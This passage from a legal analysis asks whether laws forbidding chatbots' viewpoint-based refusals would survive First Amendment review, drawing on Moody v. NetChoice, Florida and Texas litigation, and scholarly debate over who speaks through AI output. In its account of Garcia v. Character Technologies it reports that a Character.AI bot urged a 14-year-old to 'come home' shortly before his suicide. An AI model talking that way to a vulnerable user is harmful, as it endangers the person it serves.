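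Thomas also wrote an opinion that no other justice joined. He too thought the majority should not have discussed particular applications. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, he doubted that broad facial challenges are consistent with Article III, the part of the Constitution that limits federal courts to deciding actual disputes. He also suggested that common-carrier law could help justify some regulation of platforms.

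Alito has a point on the narrow question, because by the majority's own account the judgment rested on the incomplete facial analysis, and the justices could have stopped there. But his objection probably matters less than it seems. The majority told the Fifth Circuit to conduct its new analysis "in keeping with" two principles, that curating speech is protected and that a state may not burden some views to advance others. Both come from older holdings that already bind lower courts. Judges on those courts also know that five justices have said how they would vote on the same facts.

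That prediction is weaker for chatbots, because the facts are different and because one of the five, Barrett, wrote separately about AI.

### Algorithms, AI and footnote 5

Barrett agreed with the majority about editorial discretion, but warned that "technology may attenuate the connection" between moderation and the human right to decide which ideas deserve expression. She worked through three cases:

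- People decide to remove posts that promote a certain candidate, and write an algorithm to find and delete them. The First Amendment protects this even if no human reviews each deletion, because the algorithm carries out a human choice.
- An algorithm simply shows each user whatever it predicts that user will like. Here, she thought, the constitutional answer might be different.
- A platform's owners hand control to an AI tool and ask it to remove "hateful" content. If a large language model works out what counts as hateful, it is unclear whether any person has made an expressive choice.

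In its fifth footnote, the majority said it was not considering feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online", without regard to independent content standards. Facebook's and YouTube's feeds fell outside that description because both companies have written rules that disfavor certain speech whoever the user is. The Court left open whether feeds driven only by user behavior have First Amendment protection.

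Under the footnote, the question is whether the company applies standards of its own. Refusal criteria are such standards, even though a chatbot writes only when a user types a request. A developer that trains its model to decline to write recruiting pamphlets for violent groups has made a judgment that does not depend on who is asking. The footnote would more naturally describe a chatbot trained only to please its users, which would rarely refuse.

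Barrett's question about AI is harder for developers. A detailed rulebook that people wrote, with examples of what to decline, looks like her first case, while a bare instruction to avoid "harmful" answers, which the model must interpret itself, looks like the third. Most real systems probably fall between the two. OpenAI's published rules are long and specific, but the company concedes that its models do not always follow them, and a refusal that no one intended is hard to describe as anyone's choice.

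Alito raised a similar doubt, noting that the people who build AI models often cannot explain why the models decide as they do and asking whether such decisions are as expressive as human ones. Jackson urged caution about applying fixed rules to technologies that are still changing. So at least five justices (Alito, Thomas, Gorsuch, Barrett and Jackson) have signed opinions that leave room to treat automated decisions differently, though none of them said that AI systems lack protection.

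Barrett also pointed out that foreign companies operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. If a platform's leaders overseas decide which views it will carry, a law that overrides those decisions might not trigger First Amendment scrutiny. By the same reasoning, a chatbot run from China could have less protection against an American neutrality law than one run from San Francisco.

She advised against bringing facial challenges. A suit limited to a specific function, such as the News Feed, would let a court examine how that function works and whether it is expressive.

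### The June 2026 order in Florida

The associations followed part of that advice. In November 2024 they amended their Florida complaint to add a claim limited to their members' websites when those sites "curate and disseminate collections of third-party speech". Both sides later asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial that a court grants only when no important fact is in genuine dispute. On June 18, 2026, Judge Hinkle of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida denied all the motions.

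His order is the most direct ruling so far on mixed curation, in which people set the standards and software does much of the sorting. Florida argued that platforms choose what to show mainly by predicting what will keep each user watching, and that algorithms do this without human involvement. On that view, there was no editor whose discretion the First Amendment could protect.

Hinkle accepted that prediction plays a large role, but he wrote that Florida was "plainly incorrect" to claim that the First Amendment no longer applies when human discretion drives some of the curation and "algorithms or artificial intelligence" drive the rest. He found it beyond genuine dispute that, at the six platforms in the associations' motion, people adopt the standards, build algorithms that incorporate them, and keep a great deal of content off the platforms as a result. He also relied on the word "influencing"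 in *Moody*, where the majority protected editorial judgments "influencing" the content of feeds and did not require those judgments to determine the content fully.

He thought Barrett's concern about how a platform uses technology mattered at a later stage, when a court asks whether the government's reason for a law is good enough. A platform that mostly shows people whatever keeps them engaged might be subject to regulation that would be unconstitutional for other platforms. This approach would suit chatbot developers. Human-written refusal criteria influence a model's answers even when training applies them imperfectly, so a refusal law would have to survive First Amendment review, and the machine's role would affect only how strict that review is. But this is one trial judge's reading, which binds no other court, and it concerns collections of users' posts rather than text that a model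 composes.

Florida's motion failed because it rested entirely on the claim that the First Amendment did not apply. Paul Taske of NetChoice said afterwards that this argument "did not survive". That is true in Hinkle's court, but the state can raise the argument again on appeal.

The associations did not win either. Hinkle wrote that the governor's signing statement and many legislators' remarks showed "rather clearly" that the law was viewpoint-based and aimed at a supposed liberal bias. He also found that the provisions the Eleventh Circuit had rejected in 2022 are unconstitutional in a substantial number of applications. Those findings were not enough for a facial ruling, because he had earlier read SB 7072 to cover almost any large online service, and the challengers had to address all of those applications too.

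Their narrower claim met the same obstacle. Hinkle treated it as "quasi-facial", the Eleventh Circuit's term for a claim that a law is invalid for a whole group it covers. Such a claim must meet the facial standard to the extent it reaches beyond the party suing. A chatbot developer suing in its own name over its own product would have a simpler case to prove. Techdirt's *Judge Says Florida's Social Media Law Is "Literally Impossible" To Obey* (2026) blames the Supreme Court for the law getting a trial at all.

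### Vagueness

The associations also argued that two of Florida's rules are too vague to enforce. A law is void for vagueness if it does not clearly define what it prohibits, because people cannot tell how to comply and officials can enforce it as they please. Courts are stricter about this when a law affects speech, since cautious speakers will avoid even lawful speech if they are unsure what is banned. Hinkle thought SB 7072's penalties were heavy enough to resemble criminal ones, and concluded that both rules are likely unconstitutionally vague as applied to at least some platforms.

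Hinkle objected to the subjective wording of the duty to apply moderation standards consistently, and he also pointed to a conflict with other parts of the law. Those parts require a platform to treat journalists and political candidates better than its own standards would, so a company that obeyed them would be applying its standards inconsistently. He added that the rule at the least "invites arbitrary enforcement".

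The other provision forbids platforms from using "post-prioritization" algorithms on posts by or about candidates. The statute defines that term to include placing material ahead of, below, or in a more or less prominent position than other material. Every post in a feed has some position, so Hinkle found that a platform could comply only by shutting down. WUSF (2025) reported that when he refused to dismiss the case in May 2025, he wrote that officials had "not attempted to explain" what the candidate provisions meant. By 2026 Florida was arguing that the rule requires chronological order. Hinkle replied that no Florida court had yet rewritten the law in that way.

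The judge might have ruled on vagueness immediately if a single platform had brought only that claim, but the trial would involve largely the same witnesses either way. He also noted a recent Eleventh Circuit decision suggesting that a speech law without adequate standards is invalid on its face. If that is right, a challenger who proves vagueness may not have to show, as *Moody* requires, that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. Vagueness could then be the quicker way to challenge a chatbot law that required "balanced" or "consistent" answers without defining either word.

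Washington County News' *Tech law fight continues into 2026* gave the trial date as September 8, 2026, and Atkins (2026), in *Free Speech Fight Over Fla. Social Media Law Goes To Trial*, described it as a bench trial, decided by a judge without a jury. NetChoice's page on the case lists nothing after the June order, and no decision appears to have been published as of early December, so it is unclear whether the trial took place on schedule.

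### Texas after the remand

The Texas case has moved more slowly. In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit sent it back to Judge Pitman to build a fuller record. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the appeals court wanted findings on which companies HB 20 covers and how their algorithms, automated tools and human reviewers work together to rank or remove content. It noted that Pitman had limited the exchange of evidence to 30 days in 2021 because the associations had said they needed no more facts. Pitman must also consider whether the associations may sue on their members' behalf, and whether the valid parts of HB 20 could stand without the rest.

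NetChoice and CCIA added an as-applied claim in January 2025. In August they filed a brief on HB 20's scope and their *Second Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), which also challenges part of a newer Texas statute, HB 3133. CCIA lists no later ruling. The 2021 injunction appears to remain in force, barring Texas from enforcing HB 20's viewpoint rule.

The Fifth Circuit has not yet had to apply *Moody*'s reasoning about feeds to that rule. It has most clearly enforced the requirement of a complete facial analysis. In *NetChoice v. Fitch* (2025), it vacated an injunction against a Mississippi law on children's use of social media because the trial court had not examined the law's full range of applications. But the associations have also won there. On July 24, 2026, according to NetChoice, the court upheld a preliminary injunction against HB 18, a Texas law on children's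 social media use. The opinion, by Judge Dana Douglas (2026), decided two pre-enforcement challenges. Neither law is a viewpoint-neutrality mandate, so these rulings are weak evidence of how the court would treat one.

In October 2026 the Eleventh Circuit allowed Florida to enforce a separate statute that bars children under 14 from having social media accounts, which shows what kind of platform law can survive. Free Speech Center's *Fla. wins key ruling allowing it to enforce law that targets social* (2026) reports that the court thought the statute implicates the First Amendment but "likely does so in a content-neutral manner". The judges remarked that Truth Social "is just as likely as Instagram to be affected" (quoted in MediaPost's *Florida Social Media Restrictions Likely Constitutional, Court Rules*, 2026). It was hard to say the same of SB 7072 and HB 20, because their supporters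 had announced which side they meant to help.

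## Is a chatbot's answer protected speech, and whose speech is it?

The platforms in *Moody* chose among posts that other people had written. A chatbot composes a new answer for each request, and usually nobody at the company sees it first. A developer that wants constitutional protection for a refusal therefore has to show that someone with First Amendment rights has a stake in what the model produces or withholds.

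The model has no free-speech rights. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), a lawsuit over a teenager's death, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida noted that a chatbot is not a "person" protected by the Bill of Rights. She cited an earlier decision about Blackie, a talking cat. According to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, the judges in the earlier case saw no need for anyone else to assert the cat's rights, because Blackie could "clearly speak for himself". The company that built the model and the person using it may still claim rights, as a speaker or as a listener.

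### The developer

A developer's claim to First Amendment protection rests on its influence over the chatbot's answers. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, compare an AI company to a publisher that starts a newspaper to report the news as reliably as possible. The company picks the training sources and uses human feedback to encourage some kinds of answer and discourage others, and the Supreme Court has long held that corporations have speech rights. But they concede that this argument may prove too much, because a company's hiring and firing also affect what it says, and presumably the First Amendment does not protect all of those decisions. People at the company have also often neither written nor seen the text. The three scholars think the question may be hard and base their case mainly on users' rights.

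Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, is much more confident. It applies *Moody* to three kinds of decision:

- The company selects the training data, and the model tends to reproduce the mix of viewpoints in it.
- The company sets alignment goals, meaning the behavior that later training rewards.
- The company builds guardrails to keep out such things as hacking instructions and hate speech.

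Barthold regards all three as editorial choices, like those of a newspaper editor or a parade organizer. As evidence that the public agrees, he cites the reaction in early 2024 when Google's Gemini image generator drew Black Nazis and Asian Vikings. People blamed Google for the slant, and Google changed the system. This shows that people hold a company responsible for what its model produces, but they also hold manufacturers responsible for faulty appliances, so it is weak evidence that the pictures were Google's speech.

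In *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, published by the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) draws on *Moody* to argue that chatbots may get weaker protection when they work more like tools than speakers. The Court in *Moody* did not rule on feeds that respond only to how users behave online, and Thayer reasons that chatbots mainly respond to prompts. He compares a chatbot to an interactive search engine and denies that it is a "modern public square". His argument has some force for the laws he addresses, which require accounts, age checks and parental controls. It fits refusals poorly, because in a refusal the company's standards override the prompt.

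The fullest argument against treating a chatbot's answers as its developer's protected speech is in Salib (2024), *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, wants AI safety laws to survive constitutional challenges. He contrasts large language models with *Papers, Please*, a video game about a border agent in a totalitarian state. The game's designer had a message and worked to make the game convey it, while the makers of a language model try to build a system that can say nearly anything. GPT-4 could describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, a subject on which OpenAI's engineers probably had no knowledge and no message to convey. And a model that names Paul as its favorite Beatle is working as intended even if its makers all prefer George.

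Salib argues that training does not change this. Developers commonly train a model toward the kinds of answers that people rate highly, which instills broad values. He compares this to a mother teaching her daughter to be kind. If the daughter then says "I love Aunt Jennifer", the mother has not said it, and she may not even like Jennifer. He also argues that the company cannot claim the words as corporate speech, because a corporation's speech rights derive entirely from those of its people, and none of them is speaking.

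Salib's argument is convincing for questions about rootworms but less so for political requests, on which developers do have views and write them down. A rule that a model must present both sides of the gun debate is more specific than "be kind", although the developer still does not choose the model's sentences.

### The user as a speaker

Many people use chatbots to write things they will publish as their own. Volokh and colleagues compare this to filming the police. Several federal appeals courts have held that the First Amendment protects such filming because the footage makes later speech possible, even though a person holding a camera is not yet saying anything. Volokh and colleagues argue that the First Amendment should protect AI writing tools for the same reason. Mark and Scher reach a similar result through *Citizens United* (2010), which protected corporate spending on political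 speech. They argue that if people may spend money to amplify their views, they may also use a language model to do it.

Salib argues that a model's text becomes the user's speech only if she adopts it after the model has produced it. In Salib's example, Amber asks her friend Betty for a haiku about fettuccine alfredo, and Betty's haiku mentions cream, which the traditional recipe does not contain. Nobody would say that Amber had made a mistake about the recipe. The haiku is Betty's until Amber adopts it, for instance by chanting it in the street. Salib makes an exception for prompts that tell a model to repeat the user's words, but thinks few people need such an expensive machine for that.

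The haiku example favors Salib's argument because Amber had no opinion to express. Someone who asks for a persuasive essay against a rifle ban has already chosen the topic and the side, so she is more like a politician instructing a speechwriter than like Amber. Mark and Scher raise a separate concern that users may control less of the result as systems become more capable. An artist directs each stroke of a paintbrush, but an AI agent may produce text or take actions that its user never had in mind. They still doubt that a court would deny protection because the speech was "unintentional."

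If this argument succeeds, it protects users against the government. A state that barred chatbots from helping people write about abortion would interfere with those people's speech. The argument gives users no constitutional claim against a private company that declines to help.

### The user as a listener

Volokh and colleagues, like Barthold, consider the listener's right the strongest basis for protecting AI output. It does not require a speaker with rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to return a postcard before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad, relying on the recipient's rights, not the sender's. Volokh and colleagues observe that Aristotle has no constitutional rights, but the First Amendment surely protects people who want to read him. *The Listener's First Amendment*, an article in a student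 law journal, reduces the question to whether the text that reached the user carried meaning. A court can answer that from the text alone.

Salib accepts that listeners have rights but argues that those rights are much weaker when the speaker has none. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), American professors wanted to hear a Belgian Marxist whom the government would not admit to the country. The Court upheld the exclusion because the government had a "legitimate and bona fide" reason, a test that is far easier to meet than strict scrutiny. Salib thinks the same test should govern most laws about AI output.

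According to Salib, the law professor Cass Sunstein dismisses *Kleindienst* as a special rule for immigration. Salib responds with two other cases. In *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), the government tried to deport a foreign union organizer who was already in the United States and so had speech rights, and the government lost. In *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), which did not involve immigration, journalists wanted face-to-face interviews with particular prisoners. The prisoners had no right to give them, and the journalists lost. Salib concludes that the speaker's status made the difference.

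*Lamont* is difficult for Salib's theory. He reads it as a case about forcing dissidents to identify themselves, which the postcard did, but the Court based its decision on the reader's freedom to receive the mail, which favors Volokh and Barthold. Salib also concedes that viewpoint-based rules are doubtful even on his theory, because a government that tilts what listeners can hear on a topic does more damage than one that restricts the whole topic. Only *Kleindienst* upheld such a rule, and he allows that the case's setting may have mattered. Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, also treats the difference between viewpoint-based rules and other restrictions as essential, and argues that rules about AI can raise serious free-speech problems when they affect human speakers or listeners.

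### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Only one court appears to have examined in any detail how these arguments apply to a chatbot's own words. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app whose bots play fictional characters, celebrities and others. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after a bot playing a *Game of Thrones* character urged him to "come home". His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google under product liability, wrongful death and consumer protection law.

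The defendants asked Judge Conway to dismiss the case. Their main constitutional argument was that the bots' words were speech that users had a right to receive. On May 21, 2025, she held that the company could assert its users' rights, as a beer vendor had once been allowed to assert the rights of young men whom Oklahoma barred from buying beer. But she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage".

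Conway objected partly to the quality of the argument. The defendants had compared the bots to video game characters and to people on social media, both of which courts had protected. She asked how they were alike, and wrote that the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She also cited Justice Barrett's doubt about handing moderation decisions to an AI tool, and thought Character.AI looked more like that example than like an algorithm that carries out a human choice.

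Conway declined to dismiss the case, but she did not hold that chatbot output is unprotected. At that stage she had to accept the mother's allegations as true, and the defendants could have raised the issue again with evidence. She also let the product liability claims proceed only in part. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reported that she treated the app as a product where the claims arose from defects in its design, "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

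FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) urged Conway to let an appeals court consider the speech question immediately, because early rulings on a new technology tend to shape later ones. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, says that Conway "punted" and that the parties then settled, which left the question unanswered in that case. The Columbia Journalism Review reported around mid-2026 that courts had still given no definitive guidance, and that a suit accusing ChatGPT of aiding a university mass shooting was at an early stage. No ruling since then appears to have decided the question.

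Judges in other cases have meanwhile drawn on Barrett's concurrence. Barthold complains that they treat the questions Barrett raised as if she had answered them, and he cites *Garcia* along with a Ninth Circuit decision in another NetChoice case and a North Carolina decision about TikTok.

### Can a refusal have protection when an answer does not?

Nearly all of this debate concerns what chatbots write. Developers have a stronger argument when it comes to refusals, because a company can have a right to exclude speech that is not its own. Suppose an American magazine rejects an essay by a professor in Belgium. The professor has no First Amendment rights, and the essay is not the magazine's speech, but the rejection is still an editorial decision by Americans who have those rights. If a model is like the Belgian professor, as Salib suggests, its developer could be like the magazine.

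Salib distinguishes laws about what a model may generate from laws about what a company chooses to post, including in its chat interface. His article addresses only the first kind and treats the second as the hard question then before the Supreme Court in the Texas and Florida cases. A neutrality mandate is mostly a law of the second kind, since it concerns what a company must make available to its users.

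Salib offers two reasons to doubt that a refusal expresses anything. One relies on an imaginary bot that reposts messages at random, except those praising Joe Biden. He says the bot's creator is not communicating a message. Five justices in *Moody* have since treated excluding a few posts as an editorial choice, which answers the example, at least for collections of other people's speech.

The other reason is harder to dismiss. Salib allows that rating a model's answers for harmlessness might express an opinion, but he thinks it is more like a factory inspector rejecting a faulty brake shoe. That comparison fits attack instructions, which a developer withholds whatever the attacker's cause. It fits much less well for the passage degrading a religious group, because the developer rejects that passage for its message.

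*Garcia* gives Salib's comparison some support. Conway listed users' inability to exclude indecent content among the design choices. If leaving out a filter is a matter of product design, a lawyer could argue that installing one is too. But Conway was applying Florida's product law, not the First Amendment, and a decision can be both a design choice and an editorial one, as a newspaper's layout is.

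Barrett's concurrence applies to refusals more directly than it did to Character.AI. Conway applied it to sentences a bot had composed, but a refusal to write hateful text is much closer to Barrett's own example of an AI tool that removes "hateful" posts. A developer would therefore need facts to show that a person made the choice. How strong its case is depends on where the refusal happens:

- A filter that blocks a forbidden category provides the best case, because it carries out the company's rule much as a platform's algorithm does when it removes a post.
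- A refusal by the trained model that follows a detailed written rule comes next. Nobody chose the words "I can't help with that", but people did choose that the model should decline.
- A refusal that follows a business customer's instructions also reflects a human choice. The choice belongs to the customer, however, so a bank that limits its assistant to banking would have a better claim than OpenAI.
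- A refusal that no rule calls for, produced by a side effect of training, has little claim to be anyone's decision. The same is true of an essay that comes out weaker for one side by accident.

A written policy is closer to a human editorial choice than an unpredicted sentence is. One of the standard arguments against protecting AI output is a theory by Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy, summarized by Lawfare, that machine output lacks "speech certainty" because no human speaker knows what the model will output as it generates it. That is true of a 600-word essay but much less true of a refusal under a clear rule, since the people who wrote the rule know roughly which requests the model will decline and why. They can't be certain, because models sometimes break their rules and a person or a system still has to decide whether a borderline passage counts as "hateful".

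Barthold rejects the inquiry. He asks how much "expressive choice" would be enough, and notes that Jackson Pollock did not know where each drop of paint would land. Newspaper editors run articles on gut feeling or as favors to friends, and courts do not investigate. He also relies on *Hurley* (1995), in which the Supreme Court let the organizers of a St. Patrick's Day parade exclude a gay group. He thinks the organizers would have had First Amendment protection even if they had excluded nobody. This is a good argument against making judges measure creativity, but it works less well for accidental refusals, because a developer may learn of a lopsided refusal only when a user complains, whereas Pollock meant to make the painting.

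*A Free Speech Dilemma* (Mwafulirwa, 2026) proposes that courts examine the "human link" case by case, considering evidence such as how much of the training data people created, whether the system works independently of human instruction, and whether prompts meaningfully shape the results. Mwafulirwa finds the link unbroken for current chatbots. In a refusal case, the equivalent evidence would be the written refusal criteria, the training records, and tests of how often the model follows those criteria.

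Evidence that refusals reflect a developer's editorial choices could also hurt the developer under the statute. If paired-prompt tests showed a model refusing to write one side's essays almost every time, as an internal rule required, that would be equally strong proof of a human editorial choice and of deliberate viewpoint discrimination. A developer whose model was skewed by accident would have a good defense under a law that requires intent, but a poor claim to have been exercising editorial judgment. Defendants may argue in the alternative, but a company that tells a jury its refusals are only about safety will have trouble convincing an appeals court that they express its opinions.

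### What each view means for a neutrality mandate

Barthold argues that a neutrality mandate interferes with an editor whenever it overrides a refusal, and that the government may not give people a right to have their opinions reflected in a model's training data or answers. Protection from such mandates would be strongest for specialized chatbots. Volokh and colleagues think that when a small group carefully shapes a model to reflect its own views, the model may well be a conduit for the group's ideas. One example is a political party's campaign assistant that declines to write for the other side. Texas's HB 149, as introduced, had no minimum size and might have covered such an assistant.

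If Salib is right and refusals are also unprotected, a mandate only regulates how a machine works, and a state would need only a legitimate reason for it. Supporters of neutrality laws might welcome that, but a government free to forbid refusals would also have wide freedom to require them. Salib developed the theory to defend laws that restrict dangerous, false and, with more hesitation, bigoted output. If refusals are protected but answers are not, a state could still face First Amendment review when it orders a company to provide answers.

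Thayer's position helps a neutrality mandate less than his skepticism about chatbots suggests. He advises legislators to avoid content-based restrictions, and expects the easier intermediate standard to apply when a rule covers all chatbots regardless of what they say. To enforce a ban on viewpoint-based refusals, a court would have to compare the viewpoints of the essays a model wrote with those of the essays it declined.

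Users' rights help AI companies a great deal in other disputes, but they do little for a company defending a refusal. Conway let Character Technologies assert its users' rights because the company wanted to supply what they wanted to receive. A developer that refuses to write an essay is at odds with the user who asked for it, and could hardly claim to be defending that user's right to read or publish it. Texas could present itself as being on the user's side.

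The developer's best reply is that companies might comply by refusing more requests. In *Smith v. California* (1959), on which Barthold relies, the Supreme Court would not let Los Angeles hold a bookseller strictly liable for obscene books, because a frightened bookseller would stock fewer books of every kind and the public would have less to read. A chatbot company facing heavy fines for uneven refusals could likewise decline both rifle essays. Users on each side would then lose an essay because of the law, which would align their interests with the company's.

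## Would a law forbidding viewpoint-based refusals survive in court?

Testing a ban on viewpoint-based refusals takes an invented statute, since no state appears to have a real one. Suppose a state passed this law:

> A company whose chatbot has more than 50 million monthly users in the United States may not make the chatbot refuse, shorten or slant an answer because of the political viewpoint the user asks it to express. This rule does not protect requests for unlawful material. The attorney general may seek a court order, but not damages, against a company that breaks the rule.

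The size threshold and lack of damages follow Texas's HB 20. Suppose also that a developer has a written rule that its model should write essays supporting a ban on semi-automatic rifles and decline essays opposing one. The developer sues in its own name over its own chatbot, which avoids the difficulties of a facial challenge.

A court would ask whether the law burdens the developer's expression, whether it is neutral, how strictly to review it, what interest supports it, and how well it fits that interest. Both sides would put most of their effort into the first question, because the state almost certainly wins the First Amendment case if the law does not burden the developer's expression.

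### Does the law burden the developer's expression?

In *Moody*, the Supreme Court concluded from its earlier cases that an order to carry other people's views raises a First Amendment issue only if the company engages in expression of its own and the order would alter or disrupt that expression.

The developer would start with *Tornillo*, the newspaper right-of-reply case. Printing a reply cost the paper money and took up space, and the Court feared that editors would avoid controversial topics so they wouldn't have to print replies. That fear applies well here, because a developer worried about lawsuits over rifle essays could stop its chatbot from writing about guns. The rest of the case fits less well, because a chatbot has no page limit and an essay written for one user displaces nothing that another user would have read.

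The developer does not need to resemble a newspaper, however. In 1986, the Supreme Court ruled for a gas and electric company that California had ordered to include a consumer group's material in the billing envelopes the company used for its own newsletter.

*Hurley* (1995) also helps companies defend their chatbots' refusals, even though chatbots answer nearly everything. The organizers of Boston's St. Patrick's Day parade admitted almost any group that applied, but refused a gay and lesbian group that wanted to march with a message of pride. Massachusetts courts ordered the organizers to admit the group. The Supreme Court reversed unanimously, because every group in a parade affects the parade's message and organizers may exclude the few messages they dislike.

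The state would answer that spectators see the whole parade, but nobody sees all of a chatbot's answers, so requiring one more essay doesn't change any larger message. Justice Alito's opinion in *Moody* supports this argument. In his view, a company that selects other people's speech must show that it exercises editorial discretion, that its collection makes "some sort of collective point", and that the speech it must accept would affect its own message. The developer's best reply is that the majority protected Facebook's News Feed even though Facebook assembles a different feed for each user.

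*303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023) is the closest precedent in one respect, because it concerned new text made to order. Lorie Smith, a Colorado designer, wanted to sell wedding websites, but not for same-sex weddings. The Court held that Colorado could not use its antidiscrimination law to make her create a message she rejected. As the Congressional Research Service summarizes the decision, making custom websites that communicate ideas is speech. Both sides agreed that Smith would serve gay clients on other projects, so her objection was to the message, not the customer. The same is true of a developer that declines the rifle essay for everyone.

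In *303 Creative*, Smith would have designed each website herself, but nobody at a chatbot company writes the chatbot's essays. Courts have not settled whether text generated by a chatbot is anyone's speech. If a judge thinks it is not, *303 Creative* would be of little help to the developer. *Tornillo* and *Hurley* would still help, because they protect a right to exclude material that someone else created.

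The state would rely on two cases in which the Court found no burden on the host's expression. In *PruneYard Shopping Center v. Robins* (1980), California required a shopping mall to let people hand out leaflets on its property. The owner claimed no message of his own and did not say that he objected to the leaflets, whereas a developer with written refusal criteria plainly objects to the content its chatbot refuses to produce.

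*Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) is more useful to the state, because the law schools in that case did have a message. They wanted to restrict military recruiters to protest the military's exclusion of openly gay people. Federal law made equal access for recruiters a condition of university funding, and the Court upheld it because the schools "are not speaking when they host interviews". A footnote in *Moody* added that the Court could not have upheld the law on that ground if it had changed what happened in classes. Opening accounts and processing payments resemble hosting recruiters, but writing an argument about gun policy is much more like teaching a class.

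In both cases the Court noted that people were unlikely to mistake the visitors' views for the host's. The state could say the same of a requested essay, since the user chose its side and the chatbot would have to write the opposite essay for the next person who asked. The developer could also add a notice disclaiming the essay's views. The developer would answer that the text appears in its own product, with no other author's name on it, and that people who see a screenshot may never see the request. The risk of confusion is greater when a user asks the chatbot what to think about a rifle ban, because many people probably would take the answer as the developer's position. The invented law avoids this problem by covering only viewpoints that a user asks the chatbot to express.

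The state is probably right on this factual point, but it may not matter, because the *Moody* majority did not make protection depend on whether people mistake the posts a platform hosts for its own views. Alito replied that protection had depended heavily on such mistakes, except in core examples such as an anthology. Only three justices took his view.

### The common-carrier argument

The state's most ambitious argument is that a large chatbot company is a common carrier, so requiring it to serve every viewpoint regulates its business rather than its speech. Justice Thomas raised the idea for social media in a 2021 concurrence in *Biden v. Knight First Amendment Institute*, a case about Donald Trump blocking critics on Twitter. ABA Journal's *Can Congress stop Twitter from blocking users?* quotes him as writing that similarities to common carriers "may give legislators strong arguments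 for similarly regulating digital platforms".

Justice Thomas also suggested that the long history of such duties "may save similar regulations today from triggering heightened scrutiny", especially if a law does not force a company to endorse speech. Goldman's *Deconstructing Justice Thomas' Pro-Censorship Statement in Knight First Amendment v. Trump* quotes this passage and objects that Thomas had strayed far from the case before him. According to the Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Thomas Suggests Rethinking Legal Status of Digital Platforms*, Thomas was not arguing that platforms are already common carriers under existing law.

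The Fifth Circuit (2022) made the argument in full in the Texas opinion that the Supreme Court later vacated. It started with English ferry operators, whom courts in the 1400s required to serve the public, then turned to wharves, railroads and telephones. Its best example is the telegraph. Western Union sometimes refused to carry messages from journalists who competed with its ally, the Associated Press, and discriminated against telegrams about strikes. An 1848 New York law required telegraph companies to transmit messages "with impartiality and good faith", and many states passed similar laws.

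The court drew two questions from this history. The first is whether the company offers its service to everyone on the same terms, without individual bargaining. The second is whether the service matters so much to the public, given the company's importance and market power, that the state may regulate it.

Under the opinion's reasoning, terms of service do not exempt a company from common-carrier duties if they are the same for everyone. Filtering some content does not exempt it either, since phone companies filter obscene calls and are still common carriers. A company also cannot avoid these duties by pointing to its habit of discriminating, because any carrier could then escape the rules by breaking them.

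Even on that court, Judge Andrew Oldham appears to have been alone in adopting the common-carrier argument. Oldham's *NetChoice, LLC v. Ken Paxton* (2022), a condensed copy of the opinion, shows that Judge Edith Jones did not join that part. Judge Leslie Southwick dissented on content moderation. In *Moody*, Justice Thomas urged the lower courts to keep considering the doctrine.

Chatbots mostly serve all comers, since almost any adult can open an account on standard terms. The developer could point out that a carrier does not make "individualized decisions, in particular cases, whether and on what terms to deal", while a chatbot evaluates every request. The state could answer that the same refusal rule applies to everyone. The state would probably win this point for accounts, but the question is closer for individual requests.

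**Do chatbots have enough importance and market power?** Their importance is easy to show. Barthold cites a 2025 poll in which 60 percent of Americans, and 74 percent of those under 30, used AI to find information. Market power is harder to show because the Fifth Circuit relied on network effects, which make a platform valuable because other people already use it. An athlete banned from Instagram loses her audience there, and Thomas compared telling her to post elsewhere to telling a man thrown off a train to hike the Oregon Trail. A user whose chatbot refuses to write an essay can ask another chatbot without losing an audience.

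The state could cite *Munn v. Illinois* (1876), which upheld price regulation of Chicago's grain elevators even though nine firms controlled them, not one. The state may therefore be able to show market power even if a few companies share it. It would also need evidence that users cannot easily switch, perhaps because an employer or phone maker has built in one assistant. Justice Brett Kavanaugh is likely to want this evidence. As an appeals judge, he argued that the federal net neutrality rule violated the First Amendment because the government had not shown that internet providers had market power.

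The common-carrier argument fails because a chatbot writes the essay a user requests, whereas a telegraph company delivers a message the customer has written. The Fifth Circuit dismissed a similar distinction between carrying and "processing" as a word game, since telephones process data too. That reasoning works against an objection about technical complexity, but it does not apply here because the finished essay contains sentences that no customer supplied.

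The same opinion gives the developer a strong argument. The court said that a state may make a company host or transmit speech, but generally may not force "the host itself to speak". It defended HB 20 partly because platforms remained free to say anything, or nothing, about users' posts. The hypothetical law requires the company's product to write the essay. To defend it, the state must persuade a court that the essay is the user's speech and the chatbot only a tool.

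The carrier argument is much stronger when the chatbot only relays, translates or corrects existing words. The state might have a one-in-three chance of winning on this theory for those tasks, but probably closer to one in ten for essays the chatbot composes. Allowing for that argument and for the doubt about AI output generally, there is perhaps a four-in-five chance that a court would find that the law burdens the developer's expression. The chance would be lower if the refusal resulted from a training accident rather than a written rule.

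### Is the law neutral?

The state would argue that its law is neutral because it protects left and right equally, but the wording makes that hard to defend. The law covers only "political" viewpoints, which limits it by subject, and a court would have to compare the opinions in different requests to find a violation. In its 2022 opinion, which *Moody* also vacated, the Eleventh Circuit called Florida's protections for candidates' and news organizations' posts "self-evidently content-based", according to the Congressional Research Service.

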